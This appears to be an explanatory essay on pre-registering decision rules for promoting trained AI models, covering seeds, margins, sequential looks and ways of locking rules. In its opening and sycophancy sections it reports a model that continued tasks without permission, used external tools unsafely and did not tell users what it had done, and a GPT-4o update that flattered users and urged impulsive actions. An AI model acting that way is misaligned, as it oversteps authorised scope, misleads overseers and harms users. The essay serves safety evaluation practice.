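Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a model, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's long-term aspiration is a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but it acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI.

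OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out separate precautions for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with alignment tests at the internal stage. According to ITHome's Chinese news report on the document, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and accepts that this will slow its releases. OpenAI had already introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it tested protections against misuse and unauthorised actions.

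In late September 2026 OpenAI decided against releasing the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, adds that the model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission and used external tools when that was unsafe.

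GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often than earlier models when a task became difficult, but Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within scope. A team that chose the most persistent of several runs could therefore pick the one most likely to exceed its permissions. OpenAI did not let greater persistence make up for the safety shortfall. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports that Jain also said the company sets an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users.

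The news reports give no figure for that bar, so outsiders can't check how close the model came or how noisy the tests were. They also don't indicate whether another run of the same recipe would have behaved better. OpenAI didn't need to know that to decide about these weights, but it would matter in deciding what to do next. Retraining with a new seed can help only if the fault varies between runs, because a fault in the data or rewards would return.

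It is unclear whether any published system card (a developer's document describing a model's tests and risks) reports results from several training seeds of the released model. Unless a card reports such results, its scores are best read as evidence about one set of weights.

### Testing the weights that users get

A test directly supports approving a checkpoint only if it was run on that checkpoint. In April 2025, The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, citing the Financial Times, reported that testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. It also reported that some safety tests used intermediate checkpoints that OpenAI then continued to develop. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

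OpenAI may have been right about those models, but further training can change behaviour considerably. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, one model became misaligned only partway through fine-tuning, so a safety test on an early checkpoint would have missed it. Training scores don't reliably reveal such a change either. In one of Verma's runs, the training reward stayed at 0.50 while the model's accuracy on separate questions fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent.

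A developer can check the claim that two checkpoints are nearly identical by giving both the same safety prompts. Suppose that, out of 2,000 prompts, each checkpoint gives a harmful answer to ten that the other answers safely. The estimated difference in their harmful-answer rates is zero, with a standard error of √20/2,000, or 0.22 percentage points, and the 90 percent interval runs from −0.37 to 0.37 points. If the equivalence margin is 0.5 points, this result shows equivalence on this kind of prompt. The developer needs no further training runs, because the claim concerns two existing sets of weights.

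A team can therefore run slow tests early, such as having experts try to break the model's safeguards, on an intermediate checkpoint and then repeat the decisive automatic tests on the final one. If the automatic test results for the two checkpoints differ by more than the margin, the team has to repeat the slow tests too. The same check is necessary after any later change to the weights, including storing them at lower precision.

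## Why the decision rule is fixed before the results are seen

A team can choose its margin, its number of runs and its tests with care and then change one of them once the scores are in. In this invented example, a team trains the incumbent and the candidate recipe with the same eight seeds and compares the two runs in each pair. Its written rule has two gates:

- Capability: the lower end of a one-sided 95 percent interval for the average gain is above 0.
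- Harm: the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent interval for the average change in the harmful-answer rate is below 1.0 point.

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain (points) | 2.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.6 | −0.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Change in harmful-answer rate (points) | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The capability gains average 1.5 points with a standard deviation of 1.12, so the standard error is 1.12/√8 = 0.397. With seven degrees of freedom, the one-sided multiplier is 1.895. The lower limit is 1.5 − 1.895 × 0.397 = 0.75, so the candidate passes.

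The changes in harm average 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 0.842, which gives a standard error of 0.298 and an upper limit of 0.5 + 1.895 × 0.298 = 1.06. This is 0.06 points above the harm gate's threshold, so the rule rejects the candidate.

### Three ways to reverse the verdict

Someone on the team now points out that the fifth seed looks wrong. It has the worst result on both gates, and its increase in harm is 2.26 standard deviations above the average. That exceeds the cutoff of 2.03 for eight values in Grubbs's test, a standard check for outliers. Without that seed, the upper limit falls to 0.50.

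A colleague thinks the 1.0-point margin was wrong, because nobody remembers why it was chosen, the candidate is clearly more capable, and 1.5 points would still be a small increase. A third person proposes training two more seeds, arguing that the result was close and more data can only help. The new runs happen to show increases of 0.2 and 0.3 points.

| Analysis | Average change in harm | Upper limit | Margin | Verdict |
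|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written, eight seeds | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.0 | Reject |
| Without the fifth seed | 0.23 | 0.50 | 1.0 | Promote |
| Wider margin | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.5 | Promote |
| Two more seeds | 0.45 | 0.88 | 1.0 | Promote |

All three proposals would have been reasonable a month earlier. But the fifth seed may be the kind of bad run that the harm gate is meant to catch. One bad run in eight is compatible with a true share of bad runs as high as 47 percent. The two extra seeds would have lowered the upper limit to just under 1.0 even if both had shown an increase of 0.8 points, which is worse than the average so far, because a larger sample narrows the interval.

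### The argument in four steps

The case for fixing the rule first runs as follows:

1. The analyst has several defensible choices.
2. Seeing the results influences which one the analyst makes.
3. The stated error rate holds only if the choice did not depend on the results.
4. A team that wants to rely on the stated error rate must therefore make its choices before it sees the results.

Analysts have choices about how to handle their data. *Assessment of Evidential Value Requires More than a Single Data Point*, a comment on research in psychology, notes that there are good reasons to exclude some responses and good reasons to keep them all. It does not regard this freedom as a problem in itself, but it becomes one when the analyst chooses based on what the data show.

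How much the choices matter varies from case to case. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) measured anchoring in language models, the pull of a previously mentioned number on a model's estimate, across 2,430 combinations of model, system prompt, question, anchor size, anchor presentation and outlier treatment. The effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Some of that range reflects real differences between models, so it overstates how far an analyst could shift the result of comparing two fixed recipes. But as Vaccaro points out, a researcher could pick three models that happen to agree and present them as a robustness check.

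A comparison by Verma is closer to a promotion decision. He tested four ways of stabilising reinforcement learning in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many subnetworks. The winner depended on the metric:

| Metric | Winner |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out questions at step 40 | COMBO |
| Highest training reward within 100 steps | GSPO, about 67 percent above JITTER, with COMBO fourth |
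| Entropy (how varied the model's outputs stay) | GSPO |

These results are compatible because the metrics measure different things and COMBO had no held-out scores after step 40. But a researcher who has seen all three may quote the one that suits their conclusion. Verma advises declaring the metric and the training budget before the comparison. He would make held-out accuracy the main metric, since training reward can rise while the model gets worse. That reason holds whichever method wins, so a team can choose the metric in advance.

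The margin and the way of averaging can matter just as much. Chavarro Polania (2026), in *Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions*, compared small pretraining recipes in 12-hour runs, using two seeds on each of two machines. A rival recipe counted as nearly equivalent to the reference if its loss was within 0.010 bits per byte in all four comparisons. Its largest gap was 0.023, so it failed. Its average gap was 0.019, which would have passed the study's rule for a cheaper model, since that rule allowed an average gap of up to 0.020. Both rules are reasonable, but the stricter one was written down before the 12-hour results came in, so readers can be fairly confident that nobody chose it to exclude the rival.

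### Whether results sway the choice

Most of the evidence that results influence analysts comes from psychology. *Encourage Playing with Data and Discourage Questionable Reporting Practices* reproduces the list of practices that John, Loewenstein and Prelec asked more than 2,000 psychologists about. The list includes deciding whether to exclude data after looking at the effect of doing so, which is the first proposal in the example, and deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance, which is the third.

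Vaccaro cites a large project that repeated published psychology experiments. Of the original studies, 97 percent had reported significant results, but only 36 percent of the repeats did, and the effects in the repeats were about half as large. Preregistered studies, whose researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, also tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Neither finding isolates the influence of choosing an analysis after seeing the data. Journals that print only positive results would produce much the same gap between originals and repeats, and researchers who preregister may be more careful in other ways.

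Even an honest team can be influenced in this way. Suppose the fifth seed had been just as extreme in the other direction, with a fall in harm of 1.4 points. The candidate would have passed, and nobody would have run an outlier test or gone through the training logs. Each of the team's checks might be sound, but the team made them only because the candidate had failed. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* says that researchers often see adding participants after a disappointing result as a legitimate way to raise power, and may not realise that it breaks the test's assumptions.

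No comparable survey of machine-learning teams seems to exist, but they probably have the same problem, since a team that has spent weeks on a candidate usually wants it to pass. The cost of training more seeds limits how often a team can do that, but it can analyse the same scores another way at no extra cost.

### What happens to the error rate

In the example, a candidate that truly increases harm by exactly 1.0 point should pass the harm gate 5 percent of the time. If the team is willing to raise the margin to 1.5 after a failure, the real margin is 1.5, and the same candidate passes about 45 percent of the time, assuming that differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.84.

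The effect of removing outliers depends on how many methods the analyst is willing to try. Morís Fernández and Vadillo (2020), in *Flexibility in reaction time analysis*, simulated this for reaction time experiments. The false positive rate could easily rise from 5 to 17 percent when the analyst had several methods of cleaning the data to choose from. Reaction times are skewed and come in large numbers, so the figure won't carry over exactly to eight training runs.

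In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published the classical figures for the effect of adding data and testing again. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives them in a table. The figures apply when two treatments are equally good, the analyst runs a two-sided 5 percent test at equally spaced points, and the trial stops at the first significant result.

| Looks at the data | Chance of a false positive |
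|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |

The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* attributes the same results to the 1969 paper, with a 14.2 percent chance of a false positive after five looks. Two independent tests would give 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 percent. The actual chance after two looks is about 8 percent because the second test reuses all the data from the first, so the two often agree. With unlimited looks, the chance of finding a difference between two identical treatments approaches 100 percent.

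The team that adds two seeds to eight after a failure is testing the candidate a second time, mostly on the same data. If it always did this, a candidate at the margin would pass about 7 percent of the time instead of 5. Moving the margin causes a much larger error. The error from adding seeds grows if the team is willing to keep adding two more, and the team will rarely have decided in advance when to stop.

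Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials and found the same looseness. The organisers of 34 had specified the number of patients beforehand, but 33 had analysed results while the trial was under way. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping early, 22 had no rule for it. So a planned sample size alone does not prevent repeated testing.

Choosing seeds by their results distorts a comparison most directly. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) calls this seed hacking and simulates it by drawing ten runs and keeping the best three as the "proposed method". If scores follow a normal distribution, the best three of ten average 1.07 standard deviations above the recipe's mean. With Verma's planning value of 5 points for the standard deviation, a change that has no effect would appear to gain more than 5 points.

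*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured a related bias on 2,047 datasets. Reporting the best of 10 seeds raised AUC (also called AUROC) by 0.016 on average, and reporting the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. According to the paper, this bias effectively vanishes in datasets of 5,000 cases, because every seed there estimates the same underlying score. The bias would not vanish for fine-tuned models, whose true scores differ between seeds.

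The argument's claim about error rates is slightly too strong. A choice may depend on the results if the team planned for this and allowed for it in the calculation, as in a trial with scheduled interim tests. It may also depend on information unrelated to the scores. For example, an engineer who excludes a run because its machine failed, without knowing how the model performed, doesn't bias the comparison. So a team must fix either its choices or the procedure for making them before anyone sees the results.

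Vaccaro argues that cheap experiments also make it easy to search for a favourable result, and that publishing the final code doesn't reveal the versions that failed. This is a reply to a quote from Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in preregistration when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone who doubts a result can run it again. Their objection does suggest a good practice, which is to explore freely on one set of runs and test the conclusion on a fresh set. The team still has to fix the rule for the fresh set before it sees those scores.

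### Harms that no gate measures

A rule written in advance can only test for problems that someone thought of, and it can miss serious ones. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, and OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it, although some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off.

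OpenAI launched anyway and completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began reverting fully to the earlier version on Monday.

The cause of the sycophancy strengthens the objection. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, likewise says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. The live comparison used the same kind of feedback to judge the model. Both the reward and the comparison could therefore favour a model that told people what they wanted to hear, and more seeds or a stricter significance level would not have helped.

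A frozen rule built from the same metrics would have approved this model, so the objection is right about what such a rule can detect. But that doesn't justify letting the team reinterpret its existing gates. A rule can set the gates a candidate must pass to be eligible and still let people stop an eligible candidate for a reason that no gate covers. Once they find a new kind of harm, they can write a test for it, as OpenAI said it was doing for sycophancy.

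### Bayesian inference and the stopping rule

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true effect before seeing the data, and updates it using the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under each possible effect. Ten scores have the same likelihood whether the team planned ten runs or planned eight and then added two. Under the standard test, however, two teams with identical scores can reach different verdicts because one had intended to stop earlier. Bayesians consider this absurd because a team's intentions are not evidence about the model.

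The two sides are answering different questions. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* states that the standard approach must keep the probability of crossing the cutoff at any look below a set level when the treatment has no benefit. That probability has to count looks that might have happened but did not. The Bayesian asks how likely this candidate is to be acceptable, given these scores. If the prior matches the real distribution of candidates, at least 95 percent of those promoted at a probability of 95 percent or more will be acceptable, no matter when the team stopped.

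That guarantee depends on the prior. To show how much, the table gives the probability under each prior that the candidate's true increase in harm is below 1.0 point, using all eight seeds from the example. The second and third priors are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

| Prior for the increase in harm | Probability that it is below 1.0 point | Verdict at 95% |
|---|---|---|
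| Flat (no value favoured) | 93% | Reject |
| Centred on 0.5 points | 97% | Promote |
| Centred on 1.0 point | 90% | Reject |

Picking the prior after seeing the scores is a fourth way to reverse the verdict. With the flat prior, the probability exceeds 95 percent exactly when the ordinary upper limit is below 1.0. A team that adds seeds until a candidate passes will therefore approve candidates at the margin just as often as with the standard test.

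The Bayesian argument also covers only the decision to collect more data. It doesn't justify leaving out the fifth seed, because the likelihood has to include every run. It doesn't justify changing the margin either, because the margin expresses how much harm the team will accept. A Bayesian team can reasonably leave its number of runs open, but it still has to settle its prior, margin, metrics and exclusions before it sees the results.

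### Freezing a bad rule

A rule that uses three seeds and treats "no significant difference" as proof of safety is still a poor rule if a team writes it down, dates it and signs it in advance. Doing so might even do harm if it persuades managers to trust the result.

A decision rule fixed in advance can still be a bad one, because fixing it only preserves its calculated error rates, and those may be poor. Chavarro Polania describes the 0.010 and 0.020 thresholds as policy choices rather than statistical discoveries. The reference recipe was also the largest of the three models in the final comparison, so fixing the rule in advance could not separate the effect of its size from that of its other settings.

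A team can criticize a written rule before using it because, unlike an unwritten rule, it has error rates that can be calculated. If the team in the example had expected a standard deviation of 0.84 points, it could have calculated that its harm gate would pass an equally safe candidate about nine times in ten, and one that was 0.5 points worse a little less than half the time. It could then have decided whether those rates were acceptable.

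Testing a rule on past decisions, as Netflix did, can also show that it is bad. But *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* warns that selection bias affects these tests too, and that adding more past experiments doesn't remove it. The paper's solution is to split each experiment, choose the winner on one part and measure it on the other. A team with only a few training runs per decision would have little to split.

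A researcher can also explore in private and then "preregister" the analysis that worked. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. This won't stop someone who is willing to lie, but lying on the record is riskier than leaving something out.

### Discretion that may block but not rescue

Experts often know things that a rule leaves out. Pocock wanted more formal stopping rules for cancer trials, but he did not expect doctors to accept a significance test as the only criterion. He thought the final decision would remain subjective because doctors would also weigh earlier experience and evidence from other trials. The GPT-4o release seems to support him, since the testers' impression was right and the measurements were misleading.

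But in April 2025, people at OpenAI were free to weigh the testers' doubts against the numbers rather than follow a rigid formula. They chose to launch, which OpenAI now calls "the wrong call". The case shows that expert impressions can contain information that the metrics miss, but decision-makers may not use that information well, especially when the numbers are good and the company already wants to launch.

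One compromise is to let experts block a candidate that has passed every gate, but let nobody promote a candidate that has failed one. If an unacceptable candidate has a 5 percent chance of passing the gates, a veto can only lower its chance of promotion, even if the expert's reasons are poor. If experts could also promote failed candidates, and did so for one in ten of the unacceptable ones, that chance would rise to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5 percent before any vetoes.

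Letting expert testers block a model means that more good candidates fail. If 80 percent of good candidates pass the gates and experts wrongly block one in ten of those, 72 percent get through. Whether the veto is worthwhile depends on how often experts object to models that are fine, and OpenAI has not published that number. In hindsight, the testers' "slightly off" remark was a warning, but a rule that blocks on every such remark would stop half of the good updates if testers say the same about half of them.

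After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good. This covers half of the compromise, but the same list of changes also includes weighing quantitative and qualitative signals together, which leaves open whether a good impression could offset a bad score.

The compromise, like any rule that keeps the incumbent by default, works badly when the incumbent is dangerous. A team can prepare for this by writing a separate rule for urgent repairs, with fewer gates. An expert who instead waives a gate at decision time may be right about that case, but the next team with a favourite candidate will also claim that its case is urgent.

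In the eight-seed example, an engineer may sincerely believe that a faulty machine spoiled the fifth run. Under the compromise, the team can't promote the candidate because of that belief. The engineer can look for the fault, and if it is real, the team can write a rule for which faults disqualify a run, then propose the candidate again with new seeds.

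## Writing, locking and amending the rule

A frozen rule protects a comparison only if it leaves the team nothing to choose later. The rule "Promote the candidate if it is better and no less safe" leaves almost everything open, including the test, the number of seeds and the meaning of "no less safe".

### What the rule has to settle

The table shows a complete rule for an invented comparison. A team can use it as a template by replacing the entries in the middle column.

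| Item | Entry | What the team could otherwise do after seeing scores |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | Code, base model and data of candidate and incumbent, each by version | Adjust the candidate halfway and keep its good early runs |
| Seeds | 201 to 212 for both recipes | Train more seeds and report the best ones |
| Checkpoint | The last step of each run | Pick the step with the best test score |
| Tests and grader | 2,000 maths questions and 3,000 harmful requests, one answer each at temperature 0.7; judge model and its instructions by version | Switch to a judge that flags fewer answers |
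| Metrics | Share of maths questions solved; share of harmful answers | Quote whichever metric improved |
| Margins | Gain above 0; increase in harmful answers below 1.0 point | Widen the margin |
| Formula | One-sided 95 percent t limits on paired differences, computed by a named script | Try an unpaired test or a bootstrap |
| Failed runs | Machine fault: same seed again, at most twice. Diverged run: keep its scores; two or more reject the candidate | Call a bad run a failure and drop it |
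| Looks | One, after all 12 pairs | Stop at a lucky moment |
| Default | Keep the incumbent unless both gates pass | Treat an unclear result as a pass |
| Who decides | An engineer from another team runs the script; the safety lead may block a pass; nobody may overturn a failure | Let the candidate's keenest supporter judge the exceptions |

The team should also record why it chose each margin and how often the rule would pass a good candidate and a bad one. If the reason is not recorded, a colleague can later argue that the margin was arbitrary, as happened in the eight-seed example.

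Vague wording leaves choices open even when every item has an entry. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied small language models that learn a grammatical rule and then lose it during the same training run. They predicted that one of their interventions would leave unrelated abilities unchanged "within noise", but they did not define the phrase until they scored the prediction, when they chose a tolerance of 0.05. The choice did not affect the verdict because the unrelated scores stayed between 0.98 and 1.00, but it could have if the result had been closer.

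A rule can also refer to something that doesn't exist. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) rebuilt and tested a model that predicts how a four-legged robot will move. One of his rules required a comparison with a baseline that his software never computed. He noticed and committed a replacement before he computed its result.

A dry run on made-up scores would catch both problems. For one set of experiments, Li and Sreedhar wrote a second analysis program from the text of the rule, without using the first program's code. They read the real results only after both programs had given the same 19 verdicts on made-up data. If two people read a rule differently, their programs will probably disagree in such a test, and the team can fix the wording before anyone knows which reading favours the candidate.

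### Frozen rules and their outcomes

*TypedCSIP* (Liu and Tan, 2026) has an unusually complete rule for a fine-tuning comparison. Its models judge whether a local Chinese regulation conflicts with a higher law and, if so, in which of four ways. The new method first trains the model on experts' corrections of conflicting regulations, which the baseline never sees. Liu and Tan trained models with both methods, using the same 18 seeds, and compared their macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives every class equal weight. The new method would pass only if its average gain was at least 0.8 points and two 95 percent confidence intervals for that gain were entirely above zero, one calculated from the t distribution and the other by resampling the seeds.

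The rule barred the researchers from adding seeds and committed them to dropping the method as their main contribution if it failed on the first base model, a general Chinese one. They would test a second base model, trained on legal text, only if the method passed on the first. It passed on both, with an average gain of 0.92 points on the first (t interval 0.45 to 1.38) and 1.29 points on the second (0.60 to 1.97).

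The minimum gain of 0.8 points made the rule much stricter than the intervals alone would have. The gains on the first base model had a standard deviation of 0.94 points, so the average of 18 gains has a standard error of 0.22. With that standard error, a method with no real gain would average 0.8 points or more in fewer than one in a thousand attempts. A method with a true gain of 1.0 point would pass about 82 percent of the time, and one with a true gain of exactly 0.8 would pass about half the time.

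The result still comes from one test set of 696 items. When Liu and Tan resampled the items instead of the seeds, the interval for the first base model ran from −0.41 to 2.25 points. They had said in advance that this interval could not change the verdict. That was reasonable for a claim about training runs on this benchmark, but the method may not show the same gain on other regulations.

Li and Sreedhar used only three seeds for each condition and required at least two to support a claim. They could not add seeds once they had read a verdict. They also trained three more seeds with identical settings and left the results unread, so that they could later test two further predictions once. These runs took about 8 of the project's 36 GPU-hours of training, and their results were still unread when the paper came out.

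Li and Sreedhar report 42 registered predictions, of which 22 were right, 12 were wrong, and eight could not be scored because a validity check had failed. They counted one prediction as wrong because it missed its threshold by 0.008. In another case, an edit to the training data damaged unrelated abilities in two of three runs, so they discarded a result that would have confirmed their prediction. With 12 failures among 34 scored predictions, they are unlikely to have written the rules to fit the results.

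Chavarro Polania wrote a separate gate for each stage of his pretraining comparison. Three recipes ran for 2 minutes to check the equipment. All 12 recipes then ran for 5 minutes and for 10 minutes. Nine repeated the 10-minute stage with a new seed, four went on to run for an hour, and three ran for 12 hours.

The reference recipe eventually won, but after 5 minutes it ranked tenth of twelve on one machine and eighth on the other. In the repeated 10-minute comparison it ranked fourth on average, so a rule that kept the top three would have eliminated it. It stayed in because the plan reserved a place for the reference regardless of its early score. The recipe that led after 10 minutes ranked last of the three at 12 hours.

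The rival that failed the 0.010 limit would have passed a looser rule on its average, but it exceeded the declared limit in all four comparisons, with a smallest gap of 0.0155. The gap changed by less than 0.001 between seeds and by about 0.007 between machines, so more seeds on the same machines would probably not have changed the verdict. The third recipe, a cheaper model, was allowed to trail by 0.020 on average but trailed by 0.033.

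Chavarro Polania did not start any 24-hour runs. The whole study took 169 GPU-hours, while running all nine recipes from the repeated 10-minute stage for 12 hours would have taken 432. But nobody knows whether one of the dropped recipes would have won.

Failing a gate is more informative if some other method can pass it. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested 3,520 rules for cutting short a model's reasoning once its answer stops changing. They fixed three gates in advance, each requiring a rule to save tokens without losing much accuracy. On one set of problems, 478 rules passed at least one gate. On a separate set reserved for choosing a rule, none passed any gate, so they carried no rule forward. A different method, which stops when the model is confident in a trial answer, passed all three gates. Since the gates were achievable, the failure was evidence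 against the 3,520 rules.

### What makes a lock credible

Colleagues have to believe that the rule came before the results. The usual ways of locking a rule differ in what they establish:

| Lock | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file | The text is the same as when others received the hash | When the team wrote the rule, unless others recorded the date |
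| Dated commit in git, a system that records changes to files | The order of changes, if the history is intact | Authors can set the dates and rewrite the history |
| Outside registry | The text and its date | Whether the team had already seen results |
| Second party that keeps the scores | The team could not have seen the results | Whether the second party is independent |

Singh used git commits to date his 35 rules and published the time between each commit and the rule's data. He committed 34 of them between two minutes and 121 hours before their data. He committed the remaining rule 2.9 hours after its runs had finished, so he withdrew the claim that he had fixed it in advance but kept the rule in the table.

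Thirteen of the 34 leads were under half an hour. A short lead can be enough if the runs start afterwards. Singh committed one rule two minutes before he launched the long training runs it governed, so nobody could have known their results. But some of his other rules had leads of about ten minutes and governed new measurements on models he had already trained. He could have tried those measurements privately first, and the commit dates can't show that he didn't. Singh also discloses that he rewrote the project's history once, which changed the identifiers of two commits. The dates are therefore weaker evidence for readers who don't already trust him.

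Liu and Tan used an outside registry, the Open Science Framework, which dates each version itself and keeps the old ones. They also registered hashes of their training and analysis scripts. During training, a filter removed all scores from the logs, so the person watching the runs could see only whether they were still going.

Liu and Tan also made it hard to choose favourable seeds. A short program took the first eight characters of the hash of an earlier registration, converted them to the number 2,248,653,989 and used it to draw 18 seeds and 12 backups, excluding every seed they had used before. Anyone can run the program and get the same list. But Liu and Tan already knew the hash when they wrote the program, so a dishonest team in their position could have written several versions and kept the one with the best seeds. A team can prevent this by registering the program with a future public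 number as its input, such as the result of next week's lottery.

A promotion rule can also include a forecast of how the model will behave after release. In its Deployment Simulation, OpenAI fixed its predictions of GPT-5.4's failure rates before it saw the usage data. If a team writes down the rate of harmful answers it expects, it can later check whether its safety test measured what matters to users.

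For a promotion inside a company, the most useful lock is probably to have a second team run the tests, which need not take much work. The training team can hand over its checkpoints under random code names, and the second team can release all the scores together once the last run is scored. This prevents anyone who wants the candidate to pass from looking at the scores early or dropping a run because of its score.

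### Runs that fail

The rule has to specify what happens to runs that don't finish. Liu and Tan's software was set to retry the same seed up to twice after an infrastructure failure, such as a lost connection. After a training failure, it would replace the seed with the next unused one from the backup list. The software classified failures by searching the error messages for fixed phrases, so no person could judge a run by its score. None of the 18 seeds failed on either base model, so the policy was never needed.

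Retrying a run after a machine fault is legitimate because the fault has nothing to do with the recipe, but the retry does not recover the lost model. Chang and colleagues found that two pretraining runs with the same seed were barely more alike than runs with different seeds. A retry can therefore amount to a new draw from the recipe, which is harmless if the decision to retry did not depend on how the run was going.

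Replacing a run that diverged, so that its training loss grew out of control, can hide a defect in the recipe. Suppose the incumbent always scores 75. The candidate scores 80 in four runs out of five and diverges in the fifth, scoring 20. Its true average is 68, but a team that replaces every diverged run will measure 80 and promote it. Anyone who later trains a model with that recipe will have a one in five chance of getting a useless one.

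Replacing diverged runs is fine if the team only wants to know whether the successful runs are better, as long as it reports how many it replaced. If the team wants to adopt the recipe, the diverged runs have to count as results. It can keep their scores in the average, limit how many are allowed, or make an automatic restart part of the recipe and apply it to both models. Even 18 runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 15 percent, at 95 percent confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/18)).

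It can be unclear whether the infrastructure or the recipe caused a failure. Liu and Tan classified running out of memory as an infrastructure failure. But their new method needs more memory than the baseline because it processes two batches of data at each step, and they had to shrink one batch before launch to make it fit. If a candidate runs out of memory on hardware where the incumbent runs easily, the recipe is at fault. A useful test is whether the failure would probably recur if another team ran the recipe on working machines.

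When the team compares runs in pairs, it has to train both recipes with any replacement seed. Otherwise the pair no longer shares a seed, and the planned formula doesn't apply.

### Adding seeds by plan

A team can look at its results before all the runs are in and stop early if the answer is clear, provided it plans the looks in advance. Two unplanned looks at the usual limit of 1.96 standard errors raise the chance of a false positive from 5 to 8 percent. A group-sequential design keeps it at 5 percent with stricter limits. If the second look comes after twice as many runs as the first, the team can use a limit of 2.18 at both looks (Pocock's design), or 2.80 at the first and 1.98 at the second (O'Brien and Fleming's).

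The table applies both designs to the earlier case with a standard deviation of 5 points and a true gain of 5 points. All three designs have at least 80 percent power.

| Design | Runs of each recipe at each look | Limits | Chance of stopping at the first look | Average runs of each recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One look | 16 | 1.96 | none | 16 |
| Same limit twice | 9, then 18 | 2.18, 2.18 | 48% | 13.7 |
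| Strict limit first | 8, then 16 | 2.80, 1.98 | 21% | 14.3 |

Using the same limit twice saves more runs when the gain is real, but the team has to be ready to train 18 of each. Starting with a strict limit usually suits promotion better. It has almost no drawback, because the final test is nearly the same as an ordinary one. It also makes early passes rarer, which helps because an early pass leaves the team with few runs for judging safety.

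These limits hold for a two-sided 5 percent test. For a safety gate with a one-sided 5 percent error rate, the limits are either 1.88 at both looks, or 2.37 at the first and 1.68 at the second. A team that looks after eight seeds and again after ten needs different limits, because eight of the ten seeds in the second look were already in the first.

These numbers assume that the team knows the standard deviation or has enough runs to estimate it well. With very few runs, false positives become much more common. Suppose the first look comes after three pairs, and the team divides the average difference by its estimated standard error. If the recipes are equally good, the result exceeds 2.80 in either direction 11 percent of the time instead of the intended 0.5 percent, and it exceeds 2.18 16 percent of the time instead of 2.9 percent. The gains of 2, 5 and 8 points from the earlier example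 give 2.89, which would pass the strict limit of 2.80, although an ordinary t-test does not find them significant.

The usual correction is to replace each limit with the value from the t distribution that has the same error rate. With three pairs, 2.18 becomes 5.7 and 2.80 becomes about 14, so the first look is almost useless. With eight runs of each recipe, 2.80 becomes 3.3, which a large gain can still reach. A first look after fewer than about eight runs of each recipe is rarely worth planning. The correction is approximate, so the team should also simulate the whole plan with two identical recipes and check how often it gives a false positive. The result will be more trustworthy if a few simulated runs fail outright, as real ones do.

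A team can also stop early for futility, which means giving up on a candidate that is unlikely to pass. In the design with 8 and then 16 runs, the team could reject the candidate if its average after 8 runs is no higher than the incumbent's. This rule would reject a candidate with a true gain of 5 points only 2.3 percent of the time, so it lowers the power by at most 2.3 percentage points. If there is no true gain, half of all comparisons end after 8 runs, and the average number of runs of each recipe falls from 16 to about 12.

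Rejecting a candidate early, whether for futility or because its first runs show clear harm, can't increase the chance of promoting a bad model, because it only adds a way to fail. A team may therefore reject early even without having planned to, as long as it doesn't loosen the limits for passing in return.

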